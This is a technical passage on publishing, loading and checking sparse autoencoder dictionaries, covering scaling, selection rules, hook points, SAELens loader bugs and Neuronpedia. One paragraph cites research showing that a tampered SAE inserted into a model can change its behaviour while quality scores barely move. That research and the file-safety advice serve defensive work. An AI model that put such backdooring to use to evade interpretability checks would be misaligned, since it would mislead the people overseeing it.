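OpenMOSS's library can also compute the factor separately for each token or each batch. With the batch option, a token's latents depend partly on the other texts in the batch. The dataset option avoids this, but the user needs the average length that the group measured in training. According to OpenMOSS's newer documentation, users must normalise activations themselves before calling the encoder. Anyone who skips this step makes the scaling mistake in the toy example.

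OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 Small require the user to preprocess each token's activation vector by subtracting the mean of its entries from every entry and then normalising the result. In OpenAI's sample code, the encoder returns extra information along with the latents, and the decoder takes it as a second input to restore the original scale. Gemma Scope's weights, by contrast, work directly on the model's raw activations.

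Even an instruction such as "subtract the mean and normalise" is ambiguous. The mean could be the average of one vector's entries, as in OpenAI's case, or the average activation over a whole dataset. *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, a dictionary for a model of brain recordings, uses the dataset average and stores it as an array of 512 numbers. Normalising can mean dividing by the vector's length, which gives a length of 1, or by the standard deviation of its entries, which gives a length of √d, where d is the number of entries. For GPT-2 Small, the results differ by a factor of about 28.

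None of this can be inferred from the array shapes. For example, the Olmo repository from daMS2005 has two SAEs for layer 15, each with 163,840 latents, 64 of them active per token. One works on raw activations and the other on layer-normalised ones, but only the folder name and one setting distinguish them. Their normalised errors are almost the same (0.303 and 0.305).

### Folding a scale into the weights

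A publisher who used a constant factor can spare users this step by building the factor into the weights. Suppose that the group multiplied activations by s before encoding and divided by s after decoding:

z = σ(W_enc(sx − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = (W_dec z + b_dec) / s

Taking s outside the bracket gives W_enc(sx − b_dec) = sW_enc(x − b_dec/s). In the second line, dividing each term by s gives x̂ = (W_dec/s)z + b_dec/s. The same dictionary therefore works on raw activations with these replacements:

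W_enc′ = sW_enc, W_dec′ = W_dec/s, b_dec′ = b_dec/s

The encoder bias, the thresholds and the latents do not change. In the toy example s is 0.5, so the new b_dec is (1, 0) and the decoder directions double to (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 0). The input (3, 1) minus the new bias is (2, 1). Multiplying this by the halved encoder gives the same scores as before, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the reconstruction is (2, 0) + (1, 0) = (3, 0).

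Lieberum and colleagues used a different version for Gemma Scope. They left both matrices alone and changed the biases and thresholds:

b_enc′ = (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)/s, b_dec′ = b_dec/s, θ′ = θ/s

The encoder bias now includes the subtraction of b_dec, as above. In the toy example, the threshold becomes 1.6, the scores are 2, 1 and −2, and z is (2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is again (3, 0), but the active latent is twice as strong as in the first version because its direction still has length 1. OpenMOSS's conversion also changes the latents' strengths to reflect the scale of the model's own activations.

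Both versions are correct, but users cannot carry thresholds or steering multipliers from one to the other unchanged. A rule such as "flag the text when this latent exceeds 1.5" would flag the text in the second version but not in the first. In steering, adding five times the latent's direction to the residual stream moves it twice as far in the first version, because the direction is twice as long there. A file with its scale folded in should include the original factor so that users can convert latent strengths from the training run.

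A scaling factor can be folded into the dictionary's weights only if it is constant. In layer normalisation the factor depends on the token, so no fixed matrix can include it. The file for a dictionary that uses layer normalisation therefore has to name the operation, and the user has to apply it to every vector.

### The selection rule

After computing the scores, the encoder sets most of them to zero. ReLU keeps every positive score, so it needs no further information. TopK keeps the k largest scores for each token, and JumpReLU keeps each score that exceeds the latent's own threshold.

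A TopK SAE's file must state k, because the weights don't contain it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) uses public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M that keep 16 of 32,768 latents, and similar ones for Pythia-160M that keep 32 of 32,768. The arrays would work with either value, so a user who guesses wrong gets a plausible but incorrect list of active latents. Li's definition keeps only positive scores, so a token can have fewer than k active latents, whereas OpenMOSS's documentation gives the number as exactly k.

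JumpReLU has a more serious ambiguity. Lieberum and colleagues define it to leave scores above the threshold unchanged, but the formula in OpenMOSS's documentation, max(0, x − θ), subtracts the threshold from them. The formula may be a mistake, since the accompanying text describes a threshold that scores must pass. Still, anyone who implemented it for a Gemma Scope file would make every active latent too weak. In the toy example, the score of 1 becomes 0.2 and the squared error rises from 1 to 3.56.

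BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that uses one rule in training and another afterwards. In training, it keeps the largest k × B scores across a batch of B tokens. Suppose k is 1 and a batch has two tokens, one with scores of 5 and 4 and the other with scores of 1 and 0.5. BatchTopK keeps the 5 and the 4, so the second token has no active latents. If the second token were in a batch by itself, BatchTopK would keep its score of 1.

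*BatchTopK: a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* proposes using a single threshold for all latents after training, so that the results don't depend on the batch. SAELens saves BatchTopK dictionaries as JumpReLU ones for this reason, according to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*. A library from the Kempner Institute keeps a running estimate of the threshold during training and switches to it for evaluation. The BrainLM dictionary has a fixed threshold computed over all its training activations. Anyone using a BatchTopK file needs the threshold, and k can't replace it, because TopK with the same k would give every token the same number of active latents.

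For some encoders, the file must specify a procedure. A matching pursuit SAE chooses one latent, subtracts that latent's contribution from the activation, and repeats this on what remains, so the result depends on when it stops. Decode Research notes that SAELens adds a limit on the number of rounds and a decoder bias to the original method, so two files labelled "matching pursuit" could need different code.

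### The length of the decoder directions

Many groups require each decoder direction to have length 1, so that a latent's strength equals the size of its contribution to the reconstruction. One can convert a dictionary without this property by dividing each latent i's decoder direction by its length, n_i, and multiplying the latent's encoder row and encoder bias by n_i. The latent's strength becomes n_i times larger and its direction n_i times shorter, so its contribution stays the same.

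This is exact with ReLU, because multiplying by a positive number never changes the sign of a score. It is also exact with JumpReLU if the conversion multiplies the threshold by n_i too. The single threshold of a BatchTopK file then becomes a list with one entry per latent, so a format that stores only one threshold cannot hold the converted dictionary.

With TopK, the conversion can change which latents are active. Suppose k is 1 and two latents have scores of 2 and 1.5 and directions of length 1 and 2. The original dictionary selects the first latent. After conversion, the scores are 2 and 3, so the dictionary selects the second latent and produces a different reconstruction. Rescaling is safe only after the selection, or if all the directions originally had the same length.

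OpenMOSS's library includes this as a setting, *sparsity_include_decoder_norm*, which is on by default. The encoder multiplies each score by the length of the latent's direction, applies the selection rule, and then divides by the length. In the example above, it would select the second latent with a strength of 1.5. Code that ignored the setting would select the first latent with a strength of 2. The setting also affects JumpReLU, whose threshold then applies to the multiplied score.

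A Hugging Face user, sjgerstner, had to work out this property from the weights. In *Norms of decoder weights*, a discussion thread about the Gemma Scope transcoders, sjgerstner reported that every direction had a length within 0.00000024 of 1, which is about the rounding error of 32-bit numbers. The user could not find an explanation in the paper and asked whether the team had rescaled the weights after training. Someone from Google replied that the team had kept the lengths at 1 throughout training. A second reply pointed to the technical report, where the user then found the relevant sentence.

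The information was public, but it was in the paper and the user was working with the file. The notation also differed, which can't have helped. Lieberum and colleagues describe each direction as a column of the decoder matrix, while in SAELens, which the user had used to load the file, each direction is a row.

### Where the activations come from

The name of a hook point depends on the software. The interpretability library TransformerLens provides named hook points throughout more than 50 models, according to an annotated copy of its code, *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*. OpenAI uses its own names and provides a translation. For example, its *resid_post_mlp* at layer 6 is *blocks.6.hook_resid_post* in TransformerLens. In Hugging Face's version of GPT-2, the same point is the output of *transformer.h.6*.

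Layer numbers are a common source of mistakes. Most interpretability software counts from zero, so layer 6 is the seventh layer. It also matters whether a dictionary uses the residual stream before or after the layer. Bloom's SAE labelled 7 on Neuronpedia uses *blocks.7.hook_resid_pre*, the stream just before layer 7. This is the same vector as the stream just after layer 6, so the matching SAE in OpenAI's set is number 6.

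Hugging Face's list of hidden states adds another shift, because its first item is the embedding output, before any layer has run. daMS2005 therefore tells users to take item L + 1 for layer L. The sample code in *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the description of EleutherAI's library, pairs dictionaries with hidden states in order, starting with the first of each. That is correct only if the set begins with a dictionary for the embeddings. If it begins with layer 0, every dictionary gets activations from one layer too early. The last layer also needs care, because many Hugging Face models apply a final normalisation before returning the last hidden state.

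"Attention output" and "MLP output" are both ambiguous. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs use the combined outputs of the attention heads before the final linear step, whereas OpenAI's use the result that the attention block adds to the residual stream. Both vectors have 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, so code that used the wrong one would still run without an error. Gemma 2 has a normalisation step after each MLP, and Gemma Scope's MLP SAEs use the activations after this step. Kroonen AI's sample code for Qwen3.5-9B attaches to the MLP module itself. Doing the same in Gemma 2 would give activations from before the normalisation.

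A transcoder needs two hook points, one for its input and one for its output. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)* shows a separate setting for each, and the two settings have the same value in an ordinary SAE.

How the software loads the model can also matter. TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights so that its predictions stay the same but some of its internal activations change. One option removes the average from everything the layers add to the residual stream. OpenAI's sample code turns this option off, and Decode Research says turning it off is often best when training SAEs.

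Gemma Scope's transcoders were trained on a modified version of Gemma 2. The original model normalises the input to each MLP and then multiplies every entry by a learned gain. Lieberum and colleagues moved these gains into the MLP's weights before collecting activations, so their transcoders take inputs without them. A user who takes the MLP's input from the unmodified model will give the transcoder a vector with each entry multiplied by a different gain. The paper includes a few lines of code that load the model correctly.

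### Which tokens count

A dictionary normally uses its model's own tokenizer, but the handling of special tokens can still vary. Many models mark the beginning of a text with a start token, and TransformerLens has an option to add or omit it. Later tokens can attend to the start token, so leaving it out changes activations throughout the text. SAELens has separate settings for adding a token at the start of each training sequence, at the start of each document and between documents. daMS2005 put end-of-text markers between documents and then cut the result into pieces.

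Lieberum and colleagues excluded start tokens, end tokens and padding from the data used to train the Gemma Scope SAEs. A latent's activity on the start token is therefore no evidence of what the latent means, because the SAE never learned to reconstruct activations there. The start token can also rank first in a search for the texts that activate a latent most, so it makes sense to exclude it from such searches.

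Excluding positions can change the reported accuracy too. In some models, a single direction dominates the variance because of enormous activations on a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this direction accounts for 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% when the first position of each text is excluded. Two groups could therefore get very different FVUs for the same Llama dictionary if only one of them counts that position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance after the same exclusion, so a rule that works for one model may not work for another.

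Training sequences vary widely in length. OpenAI used 64 tokens, Bloom 128, Lieberum and colleagues 1,024, and daMS2005 up to 8,192. An SAE trained on short sequences may still work on a long document, but the original accuracy figures don't cover that use.

### Numerical precision

Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit numbers in all their experiments. daMS2005 ran the language model in bfloat16 and saved the activations in float16, another 16-bit format with more significant digits but a narrower range. The sample code then converts activations to 32 bits before encoding. Decode Research found that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16 and is not sure why.

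Rounding matters most when a latent's score is close to its threshold. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so a score of 0.801 and a threshold of 0.8 both round to 205/256, or about 0.8008. In 32-bit arithmetic the score is above the threshold and the latent is active with a strength of 0.801, but in bfloat16 the two are equal, so the latent is off.

Near-ties like this are probably common in TopK dictionaries. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs, Li measured how far the best unselected latent fell below the cutoff. The median gap was only 0.008 to 0.018, in the units of the residual stream. Weakening a single latent at one layer by 10% changed the selection at the next layer in 19–25% of cases. Li did not test different number formats, but the result suggests that even two correct implementations may disagree about a few of the weakest latents. The cutoff was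 only 6–15% of the largest score, so a disagreement about the strongest latents points to a real mistake.

### The minimum fields

Settings are most useful in a form that does not depend on particular software. In pchlenski's *gpt2-transcoders*, an early set of transcoders, each file's name includes the hook point, and loading a file requires a settings class from an old training library. Bloom later re-uploaded his own GPT-2 SAEs as *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, with a plain-text settings file next to each SAE's weights, so that users would no longer need the old code. The BrainLM file instead contains the arrays, the width, k, the mean, the scale and the threshold, with a description of each.

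No format described here records every choice above. A file that did would need at least the following fields. It would have to include a field even when its value is "none" or "no", because readers couldn't otherwise tell whether it was left out by mistake.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version, and any rewriting of its weights on loading |
| Hook point | Name and the software it belongs to; whether it is before or after any normalisation; separate input and output points for a transcoder |
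| Layer | Number, whether counting starts at zero, and whether the activations are from before or after the layer |
| Arrays | Name, shape and role of each one, with the axis that runs over latents |
| Decoder bias | Whether to subtract it before encoding |
| Input scaling | Exact formula, with any constant factor and dataset mean; whether the weights already include it; how to undo it after decoding |
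| Selection rule | Exact formula, with k or the thresholds, and the stopping rule if there is one |
| Decoder directions | Their lengths, and whether to multiply scores by them before selection |
| Tokens | Tokenizer version, start and separator tokens, excluded positions, sequence length |
| Precision | Number format of the model, the activations, the stored weights and the encoder's arithmetic |

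## Loading, converting and hosting dictionaries

Most users call a library instead of filling in these fields by hand. The library's loader, a piece of code written for one group's file format, supplies whatever the files leave out. This saves each user hours of work, but an error in the loader gives all of them the same wrong numbers.

### The software

EleutherAI's sparsify is deliberately small. EleutherAI describes an early version as training only TopK SAEs and computing activations during training. This avoids storing activations on disk, but the language model has to run again for every new combination of settings. To load a dictionary, users specify a Hugging Face repository and a hook point such as *layers.10*.

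Samuel Marks's dictionary_learning is another training library. The description of one set of SAEs on Hugging Face consists of a link to a particular branch of this library and a line of code, so anyone using those files depends on that branch staying online. Language-Model-SAEs, the library from Fudan's OpenMOSS team, handles crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders as well as SAEs.

People use SAELens mainly to load dictionaries, including those of Google DeepMind, Fudan and Goodfire.

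### One load call, step by step

The standard example from Decode Research loads a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by calling *SAE.from_pretrained* with the release name *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical* and the SAE ID *layer_12/width_16k/canonical*. SAELens looks up the release name in its registry, a text file called *pretrained_saes.yaml*, to find the Hugging Face repository, then uses the SAE ID to find one dictionary in that repository. Google DeepMind published several SAEs at this layer and width, with different sparsity levels, and "canonical" is the registry's label for the default one.

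SAE IDs follow no common pattern. A Gemma Scope 2 ID looks like *layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium*, while *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* tells users to give the hook point, such as *blocks.5.hook_resid_post*. If a release name is not in the registry, users can give a Hugging Face repository name instead, but this works only for files in SAELens's own format.

That format has two files, *cfg.json* for the settings and *sae_weights.safetensors* for the arrays. Files from other groups go through a loader, which has to produce both the settings and the arrays.

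Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* shows the settings for an SAE of this kind. It has 16,384 latents, the hook point *blocks.12.hook_resid_post* and a sequence length of 1,024 tokens. The loader must also turn off the subtraction of b_dec, because the Gemma Scope team had already built it into the encoder bias. The record is easy to misread because it gives the architecture as "jumprelu" but the activation function as "relu". Someone who rebuilt the SAE from the second entry alone would leave out the thresholds and get too many active latents.

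The changes a loader has to make to the arrays depend on their source. For example, it has to rename OpenMOSS's *W_E* to *W_enc*. EleutherAI already names its decoder *W_dec*, but it stores the encoder as a standard PyTorch layer with one row per latent, so a loader has to transpose the encoder as well as rename it. This difference between the encoder and decoder confused at least one user. In the Hugging Face discussion *SAE Incorrect Fields*, dhruvbpai explains that printing one of these SAEs shows an encoder and no decoder, although the decoder is there.

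For the Gemma example, SAELens needs a *W_enc* of 2,304 by 16,384, a *W_dec* of 16,384 by 2,304, the two biases and a threshold for each latent. Together these are about 75 million numbers, or 300 megabytes at 32-bit precision. SAELens copies them into an object with functions for encoding and decoding. The object also holds the model's name and the hook point in TransformerLens's naming, and sometimes the Hugging Face name.

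The user still has to load the language model correctly. The SAELens *Usage Guide* warns that TransformerLens's default loading function alters the activations, which may break an SAE, and recommends *from_pretrained_no_processing* instead. Gemma 3 models need a separate wrapper, which the guide labels beta.

Users can then attach the SAE to the running model, which continues from the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. This makes the model's predictions somewhat worse; Neuronpedia's page for the example lists a prediction loss of 3.05 with the SAE attached and 2.94 without it. SAELens has an option to add the error x − x̂ back, so that the model behaves normally until the user edits a latent.

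The error must be computed from the unedited reconstruction. Suppose a user switches off latent i, which contributes z_i d_i to x̂. If the software computed the error after the edit, the error would include the missing z_i d_i, and adding it back would cancel the edit. An older version of SAELens's code therefore computes the reconstruction a second time without the edit.

### A common format without a written standard

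The field has no written standard for dictionary files, though it has come closer to one for attribution graphs, which show how latents influence each other and the model's output. Neuronpedia wrote formal descriptions of the graph files, based on Anthropic's formats, and a validator that lists errors and missing fields.

The output of SAELens's loaders is the closest thing to a standard for dictionaries. It would take twelve converters for four libraries to read each other's files directly, but if SAELens is one of the four, three converters into it are enough for anyone willing to use it. Other software has adapted to this. OpenMOSS's library can convert SAELens dictionaries to its own format, and the sample code on Hugging Face's page for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 calls SAELens.

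Publishers can therefore release files in almost any form and leave the conversion to others. Decode Research invites users to contribute loaders, but these can take months to arrive. Goodfire released its Llama SAEs in January 2025, and SAELens added a loader for them on 27 October. Until then, users had to find or write loading code themselves.

### What conversion errors do to results

SAELens's public release notes record the library's past errors. Most entries are a single line, so the effects described below are partly inferred. Other libraries may have had as many errors but documented fewer of them.

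**A wrong width for Llama Scope.** Safety CLI's copy of the changelog lists a fix for the width of the 32x set, the larger of the two Llama Scope sizes. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 entries, so the correct width is 32 times that, or 131,072. If the wrong number was in the SAE's settings, the arrays would not have fitted and loading would have failed. A wrong width in the registry's links to Neuronpedia could have done more harm, because latent 500 of the wide SAE would have appeared with the label of latent 500 of the narrow one, which is a different direction. A researcher who chose latents by label would then have steered the model with unrelated ones.

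Temporal SAEs take account of a token's context as well as the token itself. While adding them to SAELens in October 2025, developers corrected the layer index of the Llama versions and a hook-point ID, filled an encoder matrix that the code had left unfilled, and added a missing scaling factor. The notes list all of these fixes as steps in one addition, so they were probably made before the release. With the wrong layer index, the SAE would have run without an error, but its reconstructions would have been poor and its latents close to meaningless.

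The developers also added a test that compares SAELens's results with those of the original code. This should catch an unfilled encoder or a missing scale, but not a wrong layer if both programs received the same activations.

**Old TopK SAEs.** On 26 September 2025, SAELens' *Releases* (2025) announced a fix to "properly convert old SAELens TopK SAEs on load". Version 6 had moved k to a different setting, which is a likely cause of the problem. piwheels' *sae-lens* dates version 6.0.0 to 14 July, so the error could have lasted ten weeks. The default k for new TopK SAEs is 100. If SAELens had applied that default to an SAE trained with a k of 32, each token could have had up to 68 extra active latents. The strongest latents would still have been correct, but L0 and any count of how often a latent is active would have been too high. The old files may instead have simply failed to load, which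 would have been less harmful.

**Scaling.** Folding in a scaling factor requires changing the encoder matrix, the decoder matrix and b_dec, but the older SAELens code changes only one array. In the toy example from the previous section, scaling only the encoder gives the active latent a strength of 1.25 instead of 1 and raises the squared error from 1 to about 2.6. Later notes list a new test of this step for every type of SAE.

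**Start tokens.** Until 8 October 2025, the setting that adds a start token did not work when users also chose not to join texts together. An SAE trained with this combination may have published settings that include a start token, even though its training texts had none. Anyone who followed those settings exactly would give the SAE slightly different activations from those it was trained on.

Version 6 of SAELens deliberately changed what the loading function returns. It used to return the SAE, its original settings and a list of how often each latent was active, but now it returns only the SAE. According to SAELens's migration guide, code written for the old form will still run, with a warning. The guide names another function for getting the original settings, but Decode Research's training guide has a slightly different name for it, so at least one of the two is probably wrong. The sample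 code on the Gemma Scope 2 page still uses the old form.

Version 6 affects people who retrain dictionaries more than those who only load them. For JumpReLU SAEs, the default starting threshold rose from 0.001 to 0.01, and the default bandwidth, which affects how the thresholds are learned, rose from 0.001 to 0.05. Someone who moves an old training script to version 6 without setting these values will get a different SAE. Version 6 also removed several options, including some ways of initialising the decoder, so some old recipes need the old version. The project's own tutorial notebooks read the start-token setting from the wrong place until 10 October.

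Someone who just calls the loading function can't see most of these errors. A paper that uses SAELens therefore needs to give the version number, since the same call can return a different dictionary a month later.

### Sharing what people know about the latents

Neuronpedia publishes latent labels and records of where each latent is active, so that others do not have to rerun the model or pay for the labelling again.

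Neuronpedia identifies each SAE by its model, layer, description and author (*Sparse Autoencoder*). *GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB*, for example, is Joseph Bloom's residual-stream SAE for layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. SAEs that use the same method at the same kind of hook point form a set, and one or more sets form a release. The identifier has no version number, so if a publisher replaces a faulty file, as Goodfire did with one of its R1 SAEs, the old and new versions could have the same identifier.

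Each latent also has a number and its own page, which shows its labels and the texts on which it is most active. The labels can conflict. For latent 4530 of Bloom's layer 6 SAE, Neuronpedia shows two labels written with the same method by different OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label is about upcoming releases or versions in technical contexts, while GPT-4o mini's is "occurrences of the word 'the'". At least one must be a poor description, so it is worth reading the example texts before relying on either.

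Labels also change while the dictionary stays the same. Neuronpedia's November 2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, announced new labels for many Gemma Scope latents, generated by a method designed for newer models. In the 16K set for Gemma 2 2B, the new labels covered five of the 26 layers. Differences between labels across layers may therefore reflect different labelling methods. A paper that quotes a label should give the date the label was generated and the model used.

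People can browse this information on the website, download exports of the whole collection, or write programs that request data through the API. Requests for Goodfire's 70B SAE use the model name *llama3.3-70b-it* and the source name *50-resid-post-gf*. The API can also run this model and its SAE on up to four new prompts of 256 tokens each. This is useful for researchers who cannot run the model themselves, but the limits make it impractical for large experiments.

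Lin (2025) announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* on 31 March 2025 that anyone could copy the site's code and run a public or private version. The data came to more than 4 terabytes, with over 60 million latents, 50 million labels and 3 billion activation records from 11 models. A group can load its own dictionaries into a private copy and export labels and activations for others to import. Decode, the organisation behind the site, lists the code and data under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

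Hosting tends to lag behind the release of the weights. When the Gemma Scope 2 files were complete, Neuronpedia was still uploading data and writing labels. McDougall and colleagues' demo page gave 26 January 2026 as the expected finish date. Two days after that date, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) gave a new target of 14 February in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. The suite has over 64 million latents, about as many as all of Neuronpedia had ten months earlier.

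### Getting the same activations from different software

Even a correctly loaded dictionary gives wrong results if the software running the language model returns the wrong activations. To address this, Neuronpedia offers interp-engine, an open-source program for reading and changing a model's activations as it runs. Lin released it on 31 August (*Introducing*, 2026). It provides 34 standard hook points, with the same names for models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, and a diagram showing where each one is. This removes much of the guesswork about whether "MLP output" means the value before or after a normalisation step.

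Lin reports that it also runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash at over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library. The speed comes from vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users. On its own, vLLM gives access only to the residual stream.

Lin's team compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models and published the scripts so others can repeat the comparison. They found several incorrect outputs in other engines and helped fix them. The announcement does not name the engines or describe the errors, so researchers cannot tell from it whether their earlier results were affected.

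This kind of comparison is good evidence that the activations are right, especially when the engines do not share code, but it does not test the dictionary. If an SAE's settings specify the wrong layer, the SAE will receive accurate activations from that layer.

### One organisation or a written specification

interp-engine adds to an already heavy dependence on one organisation. Chanin and colleagues state that SAELens and Neuronpedia are "the same organization", and the site uses the library heavily. Decode Research names four people as SAELens's maintainers. One of them, David Chanin, also trained many of the recent SAEs on Neuronpedia. A few people therefore write the loaders, choose the names, host the labels and publish some of the dictionaries.

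This has worked well in many ways. Users get one interface for dozens of dictionary sets, and a fix reaches everyone with the next update. SAELens went from version 6.0 to 6.20 in 15 weeks, which would be hard for a standards committee to match. If Decode closed, others could legally continue with the code and data, but they would probably struggle to keep up with new formats, since much of that work depends on knowing how each group trained its dictionaries.

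A more immediate problem is that everyone who uses the same loader shares its errors. If two research groups load the same dictionary through SAELens and get the same result, their agreement is not evidence that the conversion is correct, because a faulty loader would make both wrong. The organisation may also shift its attention elsewhere. The blog posts listed in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* from July to November 2026 have headlines about other interpretability tools and ordinary neurons. That does not mean work on SAEs has stopped, but it is a reason not to assume that every new format will get a loader quickly.

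A written specification would move the work to the publishers, who know the right settings. A validator could have caught some of the errors above by comparing the stated width with the size of the arrays and rejecting a TopK file that did not give k. It could not detect a wrong layer number, because layer 11 looks just as valid as layer 12. To catch that error, the specification would have to require a test case with a short text and the latent strengths the publisher got from it. The test would check every step from text to latents, including the choice of layer.

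The main argument against a specification is that designs keep changing. A temporal SAE needs context from earlier tokens, and a matching pursuit SAE needs a procedure as well as a formula. A format written in 2024 would have covered neither. The migration guide also gives rapid changes in training practice as a reason for removing old options. Publishers could also ignore a specification. Several already leave out basic information such as the licence, and a longer list of required fields might make some of them less willing to release anything.

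A short specification for the common designs still looks worthwhile. SAEs that use ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU differ in only a few settings, and SAELens already has names for most of them. Decode could publish those names with their exact meanings and a required test case, and keep using loaders for older files and unusual designs. It has already done something similar for attribution graphs. Decode would still have a lot of influence, but other groups could write their own loaders from the same document and check SAELens against them.

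## Checking a downloaded dictionary before relying on it

Few publishers supply a test case, so most users have to look for loading mistakes themselves. Four checks are worth doing, because each can catch mistakes that the others miss. Before running them, users need to make sure they have the right file.

### Getting the right file

Publishers sometimes replace files after release, as Goodfire did with one of its R1 SAEs. Hugging Face keeps each version of a repository and identifies it by a commit hash. A download request normally fetches the newest version, but one that includes a hash (a pinned revision) always fetches the same files. A paper that uses a dictionary should therefore give the hash.

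A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. Two copies with the same checksum are almost certainly identical, so comparing checksums can show that a download is damaged or that two groups have different versions. The comparison offers little protection against tampering if the checksum comes from the same page as the file, because anyone who could replace one could probably replace the other.

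Opening a downloaded dictionary can run hidden commands if the file uses Python's pickle format, as PyTorch files ending in .pt or .bin often do. The safetensors format, which SAELens uses, stores only arrays and short text entries. Gemma Scope's .npz files are also safe to open with NumPy's default settings. If a dictionary is available only as a pickle file, PyTorch's `weights_only` option blocks most unexpected code.

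Who published a dictionary matters as much as its file format. Anyone can upload a copy of a well-known dictionary under a similar name, so following a link from the publisher's own paper or website is safest. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that inserting a tampered dictionary into a model can change the model's behaviour while the usual quality scores change relatively little. The checks below are meant to find loading mistakes, and a file from an unknown publisher can pass them and still be unsafe.

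### Matching L0 and FVU

The first check is to run the dictionary on text similar to its training data and compare L0 and FVU with the published values. The comparison needs the same model version, a similar text length and the same excluded tokens.

It is normal for an SAE's measured average L0 to differ somewhat from the value in its name. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan ran 24 Gemma Scope SAEs on Wikipedia text in pieces of up to 128 tokens. The average L0 was within 19% of the named value in every case, and within 3% at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

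An L0 that is far too high often means the thresholds are missing or the scaling is wrong. FVU alone would not reveal either mistake, as the toy example showed.

Using the wrong version of the model can also raise L0. In a discussion thread, a Hugging Face user describes running a Gemma Scope SAE with an average L0 of 68 on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, when the SAE was trained on the base version (ShayanShamsi, *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*). After the first token, the user counted between 56 and 155 active latents per token, with an average of about 105. The true average was at least that high, because the user's code counted only latents with a strength above 1. Someone from Google replied that this was expected, since chat models generally have larger activations, so more latents pass their thresholds.

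With a TopK SAE, measuring L0 checks almost nothing except whether k is right, because the encoder keeps k latents for any input, even activations from the wrong layer. FVU is more useful, because using the wrong layer or subtracting b_dec twice should push it well above the published value. Many publishers don't give an FVU, but Delisle and Tan list the values they measured for 44 released SAEs, and users of those SAEs can compare their own results with these.

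### Putting the reconstruction into the model

The second check is to replace the model's activations with the reconstructions and measure how much worse its next-token predictions become. It helps to first run a control that replaces each activation with itself. If this changes the prediction loss, the fault is in the surrounding code, not the dictionary.

This check exposes mistakes made after decoding. Suppose a user multiplies the activations by 0.5 before encoding and forgets to undo this after decoding. If the user also measures FVU on the scaled activations, the FVU will look correct, but the model will receive vectors half the right size and its loss will probably jump.

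A rise of about 0.1 is ordinary. Across nine models, Delisle and Tan's own SAEs raised the loss by between 0.08 and 0.24. Many publishers instead report loss recovered, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when the activation is replaced with zeros. A score of 1 means no damage.

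Loss recovered can make a serious mistake look small. The Gemma Scope SAE in the previous section raised the loss from 2.94 to 3.05. If H₀ were 12.94, the score would be 0.989. A loading mistake that doubled the rise in loss would lower the score only to 0.978, so comparing that rise directly is better.

### Trying known latents

The third check tests whether the latents have the right numbers, which the first two do not. It involves choosing a few latents that have pages on Neuronpedia, running their example texts through the model, and comparing each latent's strength on each token with the recorded strength, which is a better guide than the label.

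Comparing latent activations with those on Neuronpedia is the only one of the four checks that can catch labels from the wrong dictionary, such as one with a different width. It can also reveal a difference in scale. If L0, FVU and the loss all match but every latent activates twice as strongly as on Neuronpedia, the two versions probably have a scaling factor folded in differently.

A few matches are strong evidence. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 82, the average latent is active on 0.5% of tokens. If latents were equally common and independent, the chance of three unrelated ones all being active on the expected tokens would be about one in 8 million. Some latents are much more common than others, so rare ones make better tests. The chosen latents should also be strongly active on the example text, because rounding can switch weakly active ones on or off.

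Many smaller releases have no public examples. The best substitute is to run the same text through the publisher's code and through the loader, then compare the latents.

### Leaving out the first token

The last check is to repeat the measurements without the first token, which is often a special start token. In ShayanShamsi's 83-token text, 5,245 latents were active on the first token, and including it raises the average number of active latents per token from 105 to 167. The Gemma Scope team excluded start tokens from training, so a strange result on that token doesn't indicate a loading mistake. If the measurements match the published ones only when the first token is left out, the publisher probably left it out too.

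The check can also suggest that the start token is missing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that dominates the variance normally loses nearly all of its share when the first position is excluded. When Delisle and Tan ran the model without adding a start token, the direction's share was still 91% after that exclusion.

Some software pads short texts at the start, so the first position in the array may not hold the first real token. This probably explains why, for Gemma 2 2B with sequences of up to 512 tokens, excluding position zero left the dominant direction's share at 71%, while excluding all special tokens reduced it to 12%. The code should therefore identify special tokens by type, not position.

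A good dictionary can fail the second check for the same reason. Delisle and Tan left out the small share of extremely large activations when they trained GPT-2 SAEs. On ordinary tokens, these SAEs were slightly more accurate than standard ones. But when the reconstruction replaced every activation, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for standard SAEs. It is safer to leave the model's original activations in place at any positions that the publisher excluded from training.

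### How one direction can hide a large error

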